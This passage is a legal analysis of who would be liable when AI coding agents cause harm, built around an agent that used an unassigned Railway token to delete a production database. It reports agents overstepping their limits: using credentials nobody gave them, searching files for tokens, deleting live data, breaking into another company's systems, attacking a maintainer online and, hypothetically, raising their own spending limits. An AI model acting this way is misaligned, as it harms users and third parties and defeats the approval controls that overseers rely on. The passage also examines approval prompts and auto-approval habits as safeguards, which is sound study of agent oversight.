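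The safer design is less clear for Cursor than for Railway. The agent deleted the volume with an ordinary web request, so Cursor would have had to recognise that the text of the request would destroy data at another company. A filter that looks for known dangerous commands would miss many others. Cursor could instead require approval whenever the agent uses a credential that the user has not assigned to the task. This would probably have caught the PocketOS request, but it would also add prompts for users who already approve nearly everything.

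Cursor's most likely defences are misuse and modification. In California, either is a complete defence only if the customer's conduct was so extraordinary that the seller could not reasonably have foreseen it. Developers often leave tokens in project files, so Cursor would struggle to show that doing so was extraordinary. In most states, foreseeable misuse only reduces the claimant's recovery.

Two New York cases help show when a changed setting counts as a modification. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a danger the employer had created by altering a safe machine. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a manufacturer had made a forklift's overhead guard removable, and the same court let a jury decide whether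 that was a defect.

"Run Everything" is more like the removable guard, because Cursor built the switch. A customer who rewrote part of the program to suppress its prompts would be more like the employer who cut the hole. Even then, Cursor might have to warn about the danger, because the New York court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a manufacturer may have to warn about using a machine without its guard even if it is not liable for the guard's removal. Cursor's later advice never to use "Run Everything" would help it in a warning claim, though a jury might wonder why it still offered the mode.

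### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would give courts a list of features to look for. No court or legislature is known to have adopted it. It has four requirements:

- **Confirmation gates:** Before doing anything irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect outsiders, the agent describes the planned action and gets explicit approval.
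- **Disclosure of uncertainty:** When people may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, it shows its sources, how confident it is and what it has not verified.
- **Runtime checks:** The system regularly checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. It might make permissions expire, limit the number of tool calls or have a separate program review the agent's work.
- **Forensic logs:** Whoever controls the logging keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals, permissions and actions.

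Yao points out that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already have approval systems, but these respond mainly to technical risks, such as running a command or connecting to a network. Yao wants them to respond to legal and practical consequences too. A command that reads a database and one that deletes it may use the same network connection, but only the deletion needs confirmation.

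A user who deliberately chooses an autonomous mode may bear more of the fault, but only if the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Permission to send replies automatically would not cover inventing accusations about someone. Likewise, permission to fix a staging environment would not cover deleting a production volume.

The standard's main advantage is that a court can check whether a feature exists without working out why a model made a decision. But a prompt that users approve automatically would still count as a gate. Yao accepts that people may get used to the gates, ignore warnings about uncertainty or bypass the runtime checks, and says the standard needs testing with real users.

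When its agent acts on another company's system, such as Railway's, Cursor can't reliably tell whether a deletion is irreversible, because that depends on whether the other company offers an undo period. A service vendor could solve this problem by labelling destructive commands in a form that agent software can read, or by holding them until the customer confirms. Yao's requirements concern the agent's own system, so service vendors would need equivalent requirements.

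### The model as a component

Anthropic supplied a model that Cursor combined with its own instructions, tools and approval prompts. Under section 5 of the product liability Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component is itself defective and causes harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused harm.

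The rule protects a supplier whose sound component becomes dangerous because of another company's design. The maker of a reliable motor doesn't have to inspect every machine that uses it. If Cursor had supplied prompts that failed because of a bug in its own program, Anthropic would not be liable merely because its model generated the command.

The *Garcia* judge let a component claim proceed against Google, based on allegations that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and provided cloud services tailored to the needs of Character.AI's maker. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. Selling the same model to any paying customer is much weaker evidence of participation. A claimant would need to show that Anthropic helped design Cursor's permissions or guardrails, or that the model itself was defective.

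A plaintiff would allege that the model was defective because it tended to use credentials nobody had given it. The alternative design would be a model trained to stop and ask, but the plaintiff may find it hard to prove that more training would have prevented this deletion without making the model much less useful. Anthropic's published finding of some "overly agentic behavior" shows that the company knew of a general problem, but doesn't show that it knew how to fix it.

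Anthropic's duty to warn is also limited when its customer is another software company. Courts often excuse a component supplier that warns a knowledgeable buyer and reasonably relies on that buyer to protect its own customers. Cursor already knew that written rules might not control a model and said so in its documentation. Anthropic would be more likely to be liable if it had found in testing that its model had a specific tendency to misuse credentials and had withheld this from companies building coding agents.

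### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for holding model developers liable, though he is open to adding product liability. One reason is that product liability generally requires a company to have sold or commercially distributed the product. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so there may have been no sale. Negligence can cover careless testing and careless storage of a model that somebody steals.

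He also worries that product liability would focus the jury on the wrong things. Much of training is an automated search for numerical settings, called weights, that make the model perform well, so developers do not design each behaviour as an engineer designs a brake. The developer's mistake may be testing a model too little before release or failing to monitor its use, and asking for an "alternative design" is an awkward way to examine that. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favours product liability for AI, has written that a claimant can use a developer's choices about testing and training data to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks the product framework may distort the importance of those choices.

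His remaining objection is that product liability developed largely to protect consumers, and some courts still judge a design by what its buyer would expect. That could disadvantage the rental companies, which did not buy Cursor and had no expectations about it. Negligence law instead requires the developer to take reasonable care towards anyone it might foreseeably injure.

His argument is persuasive for Anthropic, because a jury could directly examine the company's decision to release the model after observing overreach. It is less persuasive for Railway, whose endpoint worked exactly as engineers had designed it to and could be compared with an alternative design. Negligence and product liability would lead to almost the same inquiry.

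Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law leaves some victims without a remedy. If a model repeatedly enters a company's online database without damaging anything, the company may spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself, but existing negligence law usually doesn't cover such purely financial losses. He suggests that courts require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a person did it. In the database example, a court could borrow the standard from federal anti-hacking law.

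He also proposes a malfunction rule. If a model does something that would be seriously unlawful for a person, or clearly violates people's safety expectations, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find that the developer had been careful. Axios quotes Lior as saying that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may similarly infer fault without examining the car's internal data.

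The PocketOS deletion might qualify under the proposed rule, since few people expect a coding agent to erase a live database while fixing a test environment. But the malfunction could have been in the model or in Cursor's approval system, and the rule does not determine which. A court would need Cursor's logs before it could reasonably draw the inference against Anthropic.

### Whether a developer can foresee each deployment

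A developer of a general-purpose model can fairly say it doesn't know how each customer will configure the model. Anthropic, for example, had no reason to know that PocketOS kept a powerful token in an unrelated file. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues more broadly that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court has no precaution to require.

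Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can be careless if the remaining danger is too great. Courts have said the same of companies that sell a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He has found no case in which an AI developer defended a model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent. The developers in his examples say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI argued in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University case, which Law360 reported, was about a user's plans, not its model's behaviour.

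A model developer can take precautions against excessive permissions without knowing how PocketOS or any other company configured its systems. It can expect some customers to leave passwords where an agent can find them. To test for this risk, it can put credentials in a test environment, give the model a task that doesn't require them, and measure how often the model uses them without asking. If the model often does, the developer can train it further, warn the companies that build agents, or delay its release.

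The objection is stronger when the danger comes from a customer's own choices. A developer can't know whether a particular token lets the agent delete data or only read it, or whether the customer has a backup. If a deployer tells the agent to use any password it finds and never stop for approval, the developer can reasonably say it did not create most of that risk. The developer should answer for the model's general tendencies and what it told customers about them, and the companies that can see the permissions should answer for the rest.

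Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that current US law is unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable, at least if courts consider AI socially useful. If he is right, most claims against model developers will depend on whether they were negligent in testing, releasing or safeguarding their models.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. The new law applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect volunteers who publish an agent for others to run.

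A claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during such use caused the damage, but the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. A later improvement does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

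The directive also makes component manufacturers liable if their component made the finished product defective. If a defective model made a coding agent unsafe, the victim could claim against both the model developer and the agent-software vendor. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions. When several companies are liable, the victim can make any one of them pay the whole award, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. American states' rules on shared liability vary much more.

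A third party's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim under the directive, so a vendor couldn't pay a consumer less because the deployer had left a token in a file. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Deployers are not liable under the directive merely for using a product, so victims would normally claim against them under national law.

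These rules would help PocketOS little. Only individuals can claim under the directive, although others can take over their claims. It covers death, personal injury, and damage to property, except for the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also covers destroyed or corrupted data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. The table assumes that defective software caused each loss.

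| Person harmed | Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS or a rental company | Lost business records and income | No, because the claimant is a company |
| Renter left without a car | The cost of another car | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Freelance photographer | Clients' photographs deleted by an agent | No, because the data is for professional use |
| Private user | The cost of restoring deleted family photographs | Yes |
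| Homeowner | Injury from a device that an agent controlled | Yes |

Even the private user might get no compensation for photos that a backup could restore for free. A European business in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts or on national fault-based law, even if it had bought all the software after the new rules began.

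## Assumption of risk

If PocketOS sued Cursor or Railway, either company could reply that PocketOS knew AI agents were risky and chose to use one anyway. Lawyers call this defence assumption of risk. It differs from an accusation of carelessness, because a careful person can still accept a danger, as a mountaineer does.

### Three defences under one name

Courts use "assumption of risk" for three separate arguments. In express assumption of risk, the injured person explicitly agreed not to hold the defendant responsible, for example by signing a release before a parachute jump. In primary implied assumption of risk, there is no such agreement, but the defendant never had a duty to protect people from that danger. A ski resort, for example, doesn't have to flatten the bumps on its slopes. In secondary implied assumption of risk, the defendant had a duty and broke it, but the injured person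 saw the danger and went ahead.

Many lawyers would like to abandon the phrase "assumption of risk". New Jersey's highest court said in 1963 that it was "so apt to create mist that it is better banished from the scene". According to *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002), the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would replace it with plainer terms, such as contractual waiver, no duty and contributory negligence.

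The leading California case, *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), arose from a touch football game at a Super Bowl party in 1987. Kendra Knight asked Michael Jewett to play less roughly. On the next play he knocked her over and stepped on her hand, and she eventually lost her little finger. She sued and lost. Justice George reasoned in the lead opinion that careless collisions are part of the game, so a player's only duty is not to injure others intentionally or recklessly. This doctrine, called primary assumption of risk, still defeats the whole claim.

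Secondary assumption of risk no longer defeats a claim outright in California. The state had already given up the old rule that any carelessness by the injured person defeated the claim. Some lower courts then reached the odd result that a person who took a known risk unreasonably could recover part of the loss, while a person who took it reasonably got nothing. Justice George rejected this, and a majority of the California Supreme Court agreed with his general conclusions. If the defendant broke a duty, the jury now considers the injured person's choice when it divides the loss. Most states that compare fault have done something similar.

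George also rejected the idea that people consent to carelessness whenever they expect it. Every driver knows that other drivers make mistakes, but nobody gives up the right to sue by driving to work. Even a skier who knows that a resort has neglected its tow ropes can recover damages if one fails. By the same reasoning, PocketOS would not lose a claim against Cursor just because someone at PocketOS had read about agents ignoring instructions.

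Cursor might prefer the primary version. It could argue that occasional mistakes are as much a part of using an AI agent as bumps are of skiing, and California's highest court has since extended the rule from sports to bumper cars. This argument would be a serious threat to PocketOS because the defendant's duty doesn't depend on what the injured person knew, so even a beginner who falls on a bump can't sue the resort.

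The comparison with skiing fails because flattening the slope would spoil the sport, while a coding agent is no less useful if the cloud host waits 48 hours before erasing a disk. Defendants also have a duty not to add to the dangers that an activity already has. Railway's instant deletion looks more like an added danger, such as a neglected tow rope, than an inherent one, such as a bump on the slope.

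### Knowledge of the particular danger

In Georgia, assumption of risk can still defeat a whole claim, so the courts have had to define the defence carefully. HPY Law's *Proceed at Your Own Risk* describes a $4.65 million verdict that an appeals court reversed because the trial judge had refused to explain the defence to the jury. There was evidence that staff had told the claimant not to charge at other players in a game, and he ran straight at one. The defence can also defeat claims by people who behaved well. In *Brief of Appellee* (2026), lawyers call a woman's decision to protect her mother from a dangerous man "understandable", but argue that she cannot recover damages because she knew the risks.

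To use this defence in Georgia, a defendant has to prove that the claimant knew of the danger, understood it and voluntarily accepted it. Knowing that something might go wrong is not enough. In *Vaughn v. Pleasent*, Justice Sears (1996) held that the judge should not have mentioned the defence to the jury, because nobody had shown that the claimant actually knew about the situation that injured him.

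*Hillman v. Carlton Co.*, another Georgia case, shows how specific the knowledge has to be. Hillman knew he could fall if he stood on the raised forks of a forklift, but not that poor maintenance could make the forks tilt and throw him off.

Some dangers are so obvious that a court may not require proof of what the claimant actually knew. FMG Law describes a patient who fainted on an 18-foot deer stand and blamed his doctor for prescribing too much blood pressure medication. The Supreme Court of Georgia judged his knowledge by an objective common-sense standard, although the doctor had never told him not to hunt. Railway could cite this case to argue that anyone in the software business knows not to leave passwords unsecured.

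The choice to accept the risk must also be free, which under *Saulsbury et al. v. Wilson* means that neither coercion nor circumstances restricted it. An employee whose manager insists on running an agent without approvals may have had no real choice, even though the company had one.

### Four things a deployer might do

Accepting a vendor's general terms is weak evidence that a customer knew of the specific risk. A customer who clicks "I agree" may not have read the terms, and a warning that an agent can make mistakes describes only a general danger. If the terms also release the vendor from liability, that is express assumption of risk, and the release's validity depends on contract law.

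Approving one described action can be much better evidence, depending on the description. Suppose the agent is about to delete PocketOS's database and someone clicks "approve". The click means something different for each of these invented prompts:

| What the prompt shows | What the user knew, if they read it |
|---|---|
| The name of a script that contains the deletion | A program would run |
| A web request with a delete command and a long identifier | Something would be deleted, but perhaps not what |
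| "Permanently delete the live customer database and its backups" | The particular danger |

Commercial products rarely offer the clearest kind of approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them do so. Uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of these reports. In one, the command looked like routine setup, but approving it let a script run whatever code it contained. These counts don't show how common the problem is.

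Turning on an autonomous mode shows that the deployer knew the agent would act without asking. One such setting in Claude Code includes the words "dangerously skip permissions" in its name, so users could hardly claim they weren't warned. But they may be wrong about what the agent can reach. A developer who believes that a machine holds only test passwords has accepted the risk of ruining a test system, which is much smaller than the risk of losing the live one.

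Autonomous modes also differ widely. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic promotes it as safer than an ordinary user's approvals, so a customer who switches to it for that reason has hardly agreed to more danger. Some people never choose the mode. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans, and one customer, Garner Health, made it the default for all 550 employees. A vendor that chose the setting can't treat a customer's failure to change it as strong evidence of consent.

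Yao thinks the kind of informed, specific waiver that raises a user's share of fault might also support an assumption of risk defence, but even that waiver would not cover every legally consequential act. A shop that lets an agent refund up to $50 without asking has accepted the risk of some mistaken refunds, but not the risk that the agent might raise its own limit and refund $10,000. Yao also doubts that a single permission prompt at setup does much once an agent has been running for a long time.

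Storing a token whose permissions nobody has explained is the weakest evidence of the four. Crane says he knew what the token was for but not what else it could do, which would put him in much the same position as Hillman on the forklift. Railway's documentation might help prove he was careless not to find out, but an older California decision quoted in *Knight* required "Actual, and not merely constructive, knowledge of the danger", so it isn't enough that he should have known.

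Railway or Cursor would also have to prove that PocketOS knew agents might search for tokens. Anthropic's own incident log included an almost identical example, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other tokens. But that example would count against PocketOS only if somebody there had heard about it.

### Whether people read what they approve

In an experiment on approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

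Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to reconcile with treating each click as a fresh decision to accept a risk.

People seem to be more critical of things they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this gap may exist because plans are more often worth arguing about. But users can also see from a plan what the agent is trying to do, which they often can't from a raw command.

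Users' settings also raise doubt about whether they understood the risk. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run programs such as Python without asking. In practice, this is about the same as allowing any command, because a Python script can delete files or send requests to a cloud host. Someone who wrote such a rule to avoid interruptions may not have realised how much it allowed.

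Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. The paper compares this with habituation to security warnings, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Practitioners may also overstate their care. In the much smaller study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

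Clearer prompts might not be enough to stop users from approving actions that exceed the assigned task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and the prompts described every action in plain language. The 34 participants who had to decide on each action still approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones, and 12 of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

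These approvals are harder to dismiss as reflexes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the task but which many travellers would welcome. Nobody stood to lose a real timesheet. If a real user approved a deletion described that plainly, a court would have much better grounds for finding that they had accepted the risk.

Yan also let one group write standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but then approved about two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. A user who chooses "ask" puts off the decision, so a vendor could not use that rule as evidence of consent and would have to rely on the user's later approval.

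### When ignoring prompts is careless

Assumption of risk requires the deployer to have known about the danger, and a deployer who clicked through a prompt without reading it did not learn of the danger from that prompt. The vendor may argue that the deployer was careless, and may well be right, but that is a different defence.

In California, the distinction between assumption of risk and the plaintiff's carelessness makes little difference, because either argument only reduces the award unless the defendant had no duty. It matters much more in Georgia, where assumption of risk defeats the whole claim but carelessness may only reduce the damages.

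Approving an agent's actions without reading them is more careless when the agent can reach more. If it can access only a copy of some code, a developer might sensibly let it run and check the result afterwards. Many experienced users seem to work this way. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that users allow more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. However, nobody at PocketOS would have had time to interrupt.

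A jury could reasonably expect more attention to a deletion than to a routine command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's experiment suggests that many people don't do this in practice, but common behaviour can still be careless, as the court found when it held the tug owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper*.

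The same evidence counts against vendors. A company that knows its users approve 97% of prompts can foresee that somebody will approve a disastrous one. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports, and they attribute it to frequent, uninformative prompts. A vendor that asks users to approve hundreds of harmless commands has therefore helped cause the inattention it blames them for.

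### People who never agreed

Suppose a dental clinic uses an AI agent to manage appointments and has turned off the agent's approval prompts. A patient who books by telephone does not know that the clinic uses an agent. The agent finds the password for the clinic's website and publishes the appointment list there. Her employer sees the list, which includes the reason for her visit.

If a patient sues the vendor of a clinic's AI agent, the vendor may be able to prove that the clinic read every warning and chose the riskiest setting anyway. That is not evidence that the patient accepted the risk. Consent is a defence only against the person who gave it, and the clinic had no authority to give up the patient's right to sue. The clinic's choice still matters when the court divides the loss between the clinic and the vendor, and the clinic may have agreed by contract to cover the vendor's costs.

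Disclosing the use of AI in the clinic's privacy notice would do little to show that the patient assumed the risk. She might know that an agent was handling her booking, but not that it had access to the website password or that nobody was checking its work. If she had a bad toothache and no other dentist nearby, she would also have had little choice about using the clinic.

The rental companies are in much the same position as the patient, since nobody has suggested they knew a coding agent could reach their bookings. Cursor and Railway would do better to argue that they had no duty to protect strangers from purely financial losses. The defense is also weak against the software maintainer whom an agent attacked online, because reviewing the code he rejected did not mean accepting a personal attack, even if he knew an agent had written it.

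The law makes an exception for people whose job is to deal with the danger. Under the firefighter's rule, which George classed as primary assumption of risk, a firefighter generally can't sue the person who carelessly started the fire. A court might apply the same rule if a company hires a specialist to stop an agent that is already damaging its systems, and the agent then damages the specialist's equipment.

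## When contract decides instead of tort

Unlike the rental companies, PocketOS had accepted its suppliers' terms. If it sued Railway or Cursor over lost data and business, the court might hold that the contracts, which favour the suppliers, govern the loss. It might then never decide whether either company was careless.

### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, someone who has lost only money usually can't sue for negligence or a defective product. The claimant has to show an injury or damage to property other than the product itself. In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines for repair costs and lost income. The US Supreme Court held that they had no tort claim, because the faulty turbines had damaged only themselves.

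The court's main reason was that a business can protect itself when it buys. It can pay more for a warranty, or accept the risk in return for a lower price. If it could sue in tort as well, it would get protection it had not paid for. This reasoning suits companies that negotiate over ship turbines better than it suits a small firm that clicks "I agree", but the rule applies to both.

Courts apply a similar rule to people who have no contract with the defendant. A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California rejected their negligence claims. The court saw no workable way to limit who could recover, because such an accident costs so many people money, directly or indirectly. The rental companies would face the same problem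 if they sued Railway, as would PocketOS if it sued Anthropic and had used Claude only through Cursor.

The rental companies might cite *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), in which the same court let an airport restaurant sue a builder over business it lost because of the builder's delays. The builder had contracted with the county that owned the building, but the work was on the restaurant's own premises. Railway, by contrast, probably didn't know that its customer's customers rented out cars.

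PocketOS could try three exceptions to the rule:

- **Other property:** In *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J.M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), a fishing boat caught fire and sank. The US Supreme Court allowed a tort claim for the skiff and net that the boat's first owner had added, but not for the boat. PocketOS's records resemble the net, since PocketOS added them to Railway's disk. The argument is better still against Cursor, which had not supplied the disk at all.
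- **An independent duty:** A claimant can sue over a duty that would exist without the contract. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), a homeowner accused his bank of carelessly handling his request to change his mortgage. California's highest court rejected the claim because it arose from the mortgage contract. Railway could likewise argue that keeping PocketOS's data was the whole purpose of their contract.
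- **Fraud:** In *Robinson Helicopter Co. v. Dana Corp.* (2004), a supplier had issued false certificates for helicopter parts, and the same court let the buyer sue in tort. PocketOS would have to prove that Cursor knew its claims about "Destructive Guardrails" were false, and that PocketOS relied on them. A guardrail that failed because of a bug would not be enough.

### Whether deleted data is property

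The exception for other property helps PocketOS only if data counts as property, and courts have given mixed answers. In *Transport Corp. of America v. IBM* (1994), a failed disk drive shut down a trucking company's computer system for more than a day. A federal appeals court treated the loss as purely economic under Minnesota law, although the company argued that the data on the drive was separate property. A year later, in *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics*, the same court rejected a pharmacy's negligence claim over records lost in a computer failure.

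Insurance disputes raise a similar question. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), an operator's mistake destroyed a company's database. A California appeals court held that the loss of data was not a "direct physical loss" under the company's policy, because nothing material was lost. The court was interpreting the policy's wording, not tort law, but a vendor would still cite the decision.

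New York's highest court was more willing to treat data as property. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007), it held that a person can sue for conversion, or wrongful taking, over electronic records just as over paper ones. Conversion requires a deliberate act, so it would not help against a vendor that was only careless. Still, the decision makes it harder to argue that data can never be property.

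None of these cases involved one company's software erasing data on another company's system. PocketOS would also be a poor test case, because Railway restored the database, and a court could easily call the remaining losses economic even if it accepted that data is property.

### The suppliers' terms

A claim for breach of contract depends on what the supplier promised. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) and OpenAI's business agreement. Anysphere makes Cursor. OpenAI had no part in the PocketOS deletion, but many deployers build agents on its models.

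| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anysphere (Cursor) | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Undated; online 23 November 2026 | May 2025; since replaced | Undated; online 4 December 2026 | 29 January 2026 |
| Promise about the product | None; "as is" | Works largely as documented; otherwise "as is" | Works largely as documented; otherwise "as is" | No knowingly harmful code; otherwise "as is" |
| Most it will pay | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
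| Losses it excludes | Indirect losses, including profits and data | Indirect losses, including profits | Indirect losses; any lost data, revenue or profits | Indirect losses; lost business; loss or recovery of data |
| Limits lifted for gross negligence | Neither | Both | The cap only | Both |
| Supplier covers outsiders' claims about | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
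| Customer covers outsiders' claims about | Its data; banned uses | Its content and applications; breaches of the agreement | Infringing data; breaches of the agreement | Its negligence; unauthorised uses |
| Customer is responsible for | All activity under its account | All activity under its account | Its users' conduct; code that runs without review | All uses of the access Railway provides; backups |

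ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, gives 17 June 2025 as the effective date of the Anthropic terms it captured in May 2026. It gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date of OpenAI's newer agreement (ConductAtlas, 2026). That agreement contains the same exceptions to the liability cap, which ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes, and still excludes indirect damages, according to ConductAtlas.

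Of these agreements, only Railway's is certain to have had its present wording before the deletion, and it is written for enterprise customers. A small company would more likely be on Railway's *Terms of Service*, which also include a cap and a customer indemnity. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cover anyone without a master agreement and limit Anysphere's liability to the greater of six months' fees or $100.

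The most useful promise for PocketOS would be that Cursor works substantially as its documentation describes, which includes the default approval prompts. If PocketOS had left the prompts on and the deletion ran without one, that looks like a breach, and PocketOS would not have to prove carelessness. But Anysphere excludes lost data "whether direct or indirect", so PocketOS might recover very little even if it won. Anthropic's exclusion is less complete because it names data as an example of indirect loss, which leaves room to argue that a deleted database is a direct loss.

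If PocketOS had turned off the approval prompts, it would have a harder case against Anysphere. Under both of Anysphere's contracts, a customer who enables automatic execution assumes "all risks" of the code that runs, including data loss. This is express assumption of risk, which applies even if the customer didn't understand the particular danger.

Vendors have begun to write similar clauses about access. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access to give its agents and are responsible for what the agents do. Vercel (2026), a cloud host that competes with Railway, told customers in June that they are responsible for any outside tool they give an API key. Customers who enable such tools also agree "to be legally bound by the actions taken on your behalf", according to Vercel's contract as quoted by ConductAtlas.

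These clauses fit a deployer that pastes a key into an agent's settings. They fit PocketOS less well, because it could argue that it never "gave" its agent the token. Railway's wording avoids this argument by making the customer liable for all uses resulting from the access Railway provided, however the agent got the token.

PocketOS might also be in a better position against Anthropic than against Cursor. Anysphere's agreement extends its warranty disclaimer to the companies that supply its AI models, but its limits on damages name only the two parties and their affiliates. If PocketOS had no contract of its own with Anthropic, Anthropic might have no cap on damages to rely on, though it would still have the economic loss rule.

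The contracts also affect whether an arbitrator, a judge or a jury would divide the blame. Anthropic and OpenAI require arbitration. Anysphere's terms and Railway's enterprise agreement send disputes to court but waive the right to a jury. California's highest court held in *Grafton Partners v. Superior Court* (2005) that the state's courts can't enforce jury waivers signed before a dispute begins, but Anysphere's customers have to sue in Texas. Since arbitration is usually private, a dispute between a deployer and a model developer could end without a public ruling.

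### A $200,000 loss under a $2,400 cap

In this example with invented numbers, a company pays its cloud host $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, under a contract that works like Railway's enterprise agreement. An agent deletes the company's database, which costs the company $150,000 in lost business and $50,000 to rebuild the records. The company proves that the host was careless.

| If the court decides that | The company can recover |
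|---|---|
| The exclusions cover both losses | Nothing |
| The exclusions don't apply, but the cap does | $2,400, or 1.2% of its loss |
| The host was grossly negligent, so neither limit applies | $200,000, less the company's own share of fault |

The cap makes the division of fault almost irrelevant. If the company was 40% to blame, its award would fall from $200,000 to $120,000, and the cap would then reduce it to $2,400. The company's share of fault would change what the host paid only if it exceeded 98.8%.

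Railway, the host, might also owe a credit for the outage. Thirty hours of downtime in April is 95.8% availability, for which Railway credits 25% of the monthly fee, or $50 here. Even this credit is doubtful, because it is for defects in Railway's service, and Railway would argue that its service executed a valid command.

### When a court will not enforce the limits

Courts usually enforce such caps between businesses, even when the smaller business had no chance to negotiate. California, whose law governs the Anthropic and Railway contracts, makes several exceptions.

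In California, a release generally can't excuse gross negligence, which means a lack of even slight care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. The state's supreme court held this in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city camp for which her mother had signed a release. The rule matters most for Anthropic's terms, which contain no exception for gross negligence but apply only as far as the law allows.

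PocketOS would have good reason to argue that Railway was grossly negligent, since under terms like these a successful claim could be worth far more than $2,400. It could point out that a Railway customer had lost a volume through the same command eleven days earlier, as Railway knew, and that Abdelwahab later described the endpoint as a "legacy" one that bypassed Railway's newer protections. But Railway had documented the danger and kept separate disaster backups, which is probably more than slight care.

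Section 1668 of the California Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a barbecue sauce company accused its manufacturer of trying to copy the sauce and sell it directly to the company's customer, Trader Joe's. Their contract limited damages but did not exclude them. The California Supreme Court held that section 1668 bars limits on damages for wilful injury as well as complete exemptions, but it left businesses free to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. A vendor that leaves a risky endpoint in place commits wilful injury only if it meant to cause the harm or knew that harm was practically certain.

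California courts also refuse to enforce some releases that cover only ordinary negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required a patient to sign away his right to sue before it would admit him. The court refused to enforce the release because it affected the public interest. The court considered whether the service was essential, whether the provider had much more bargaining power, and whether the customer could pay extra for protection against negligence.

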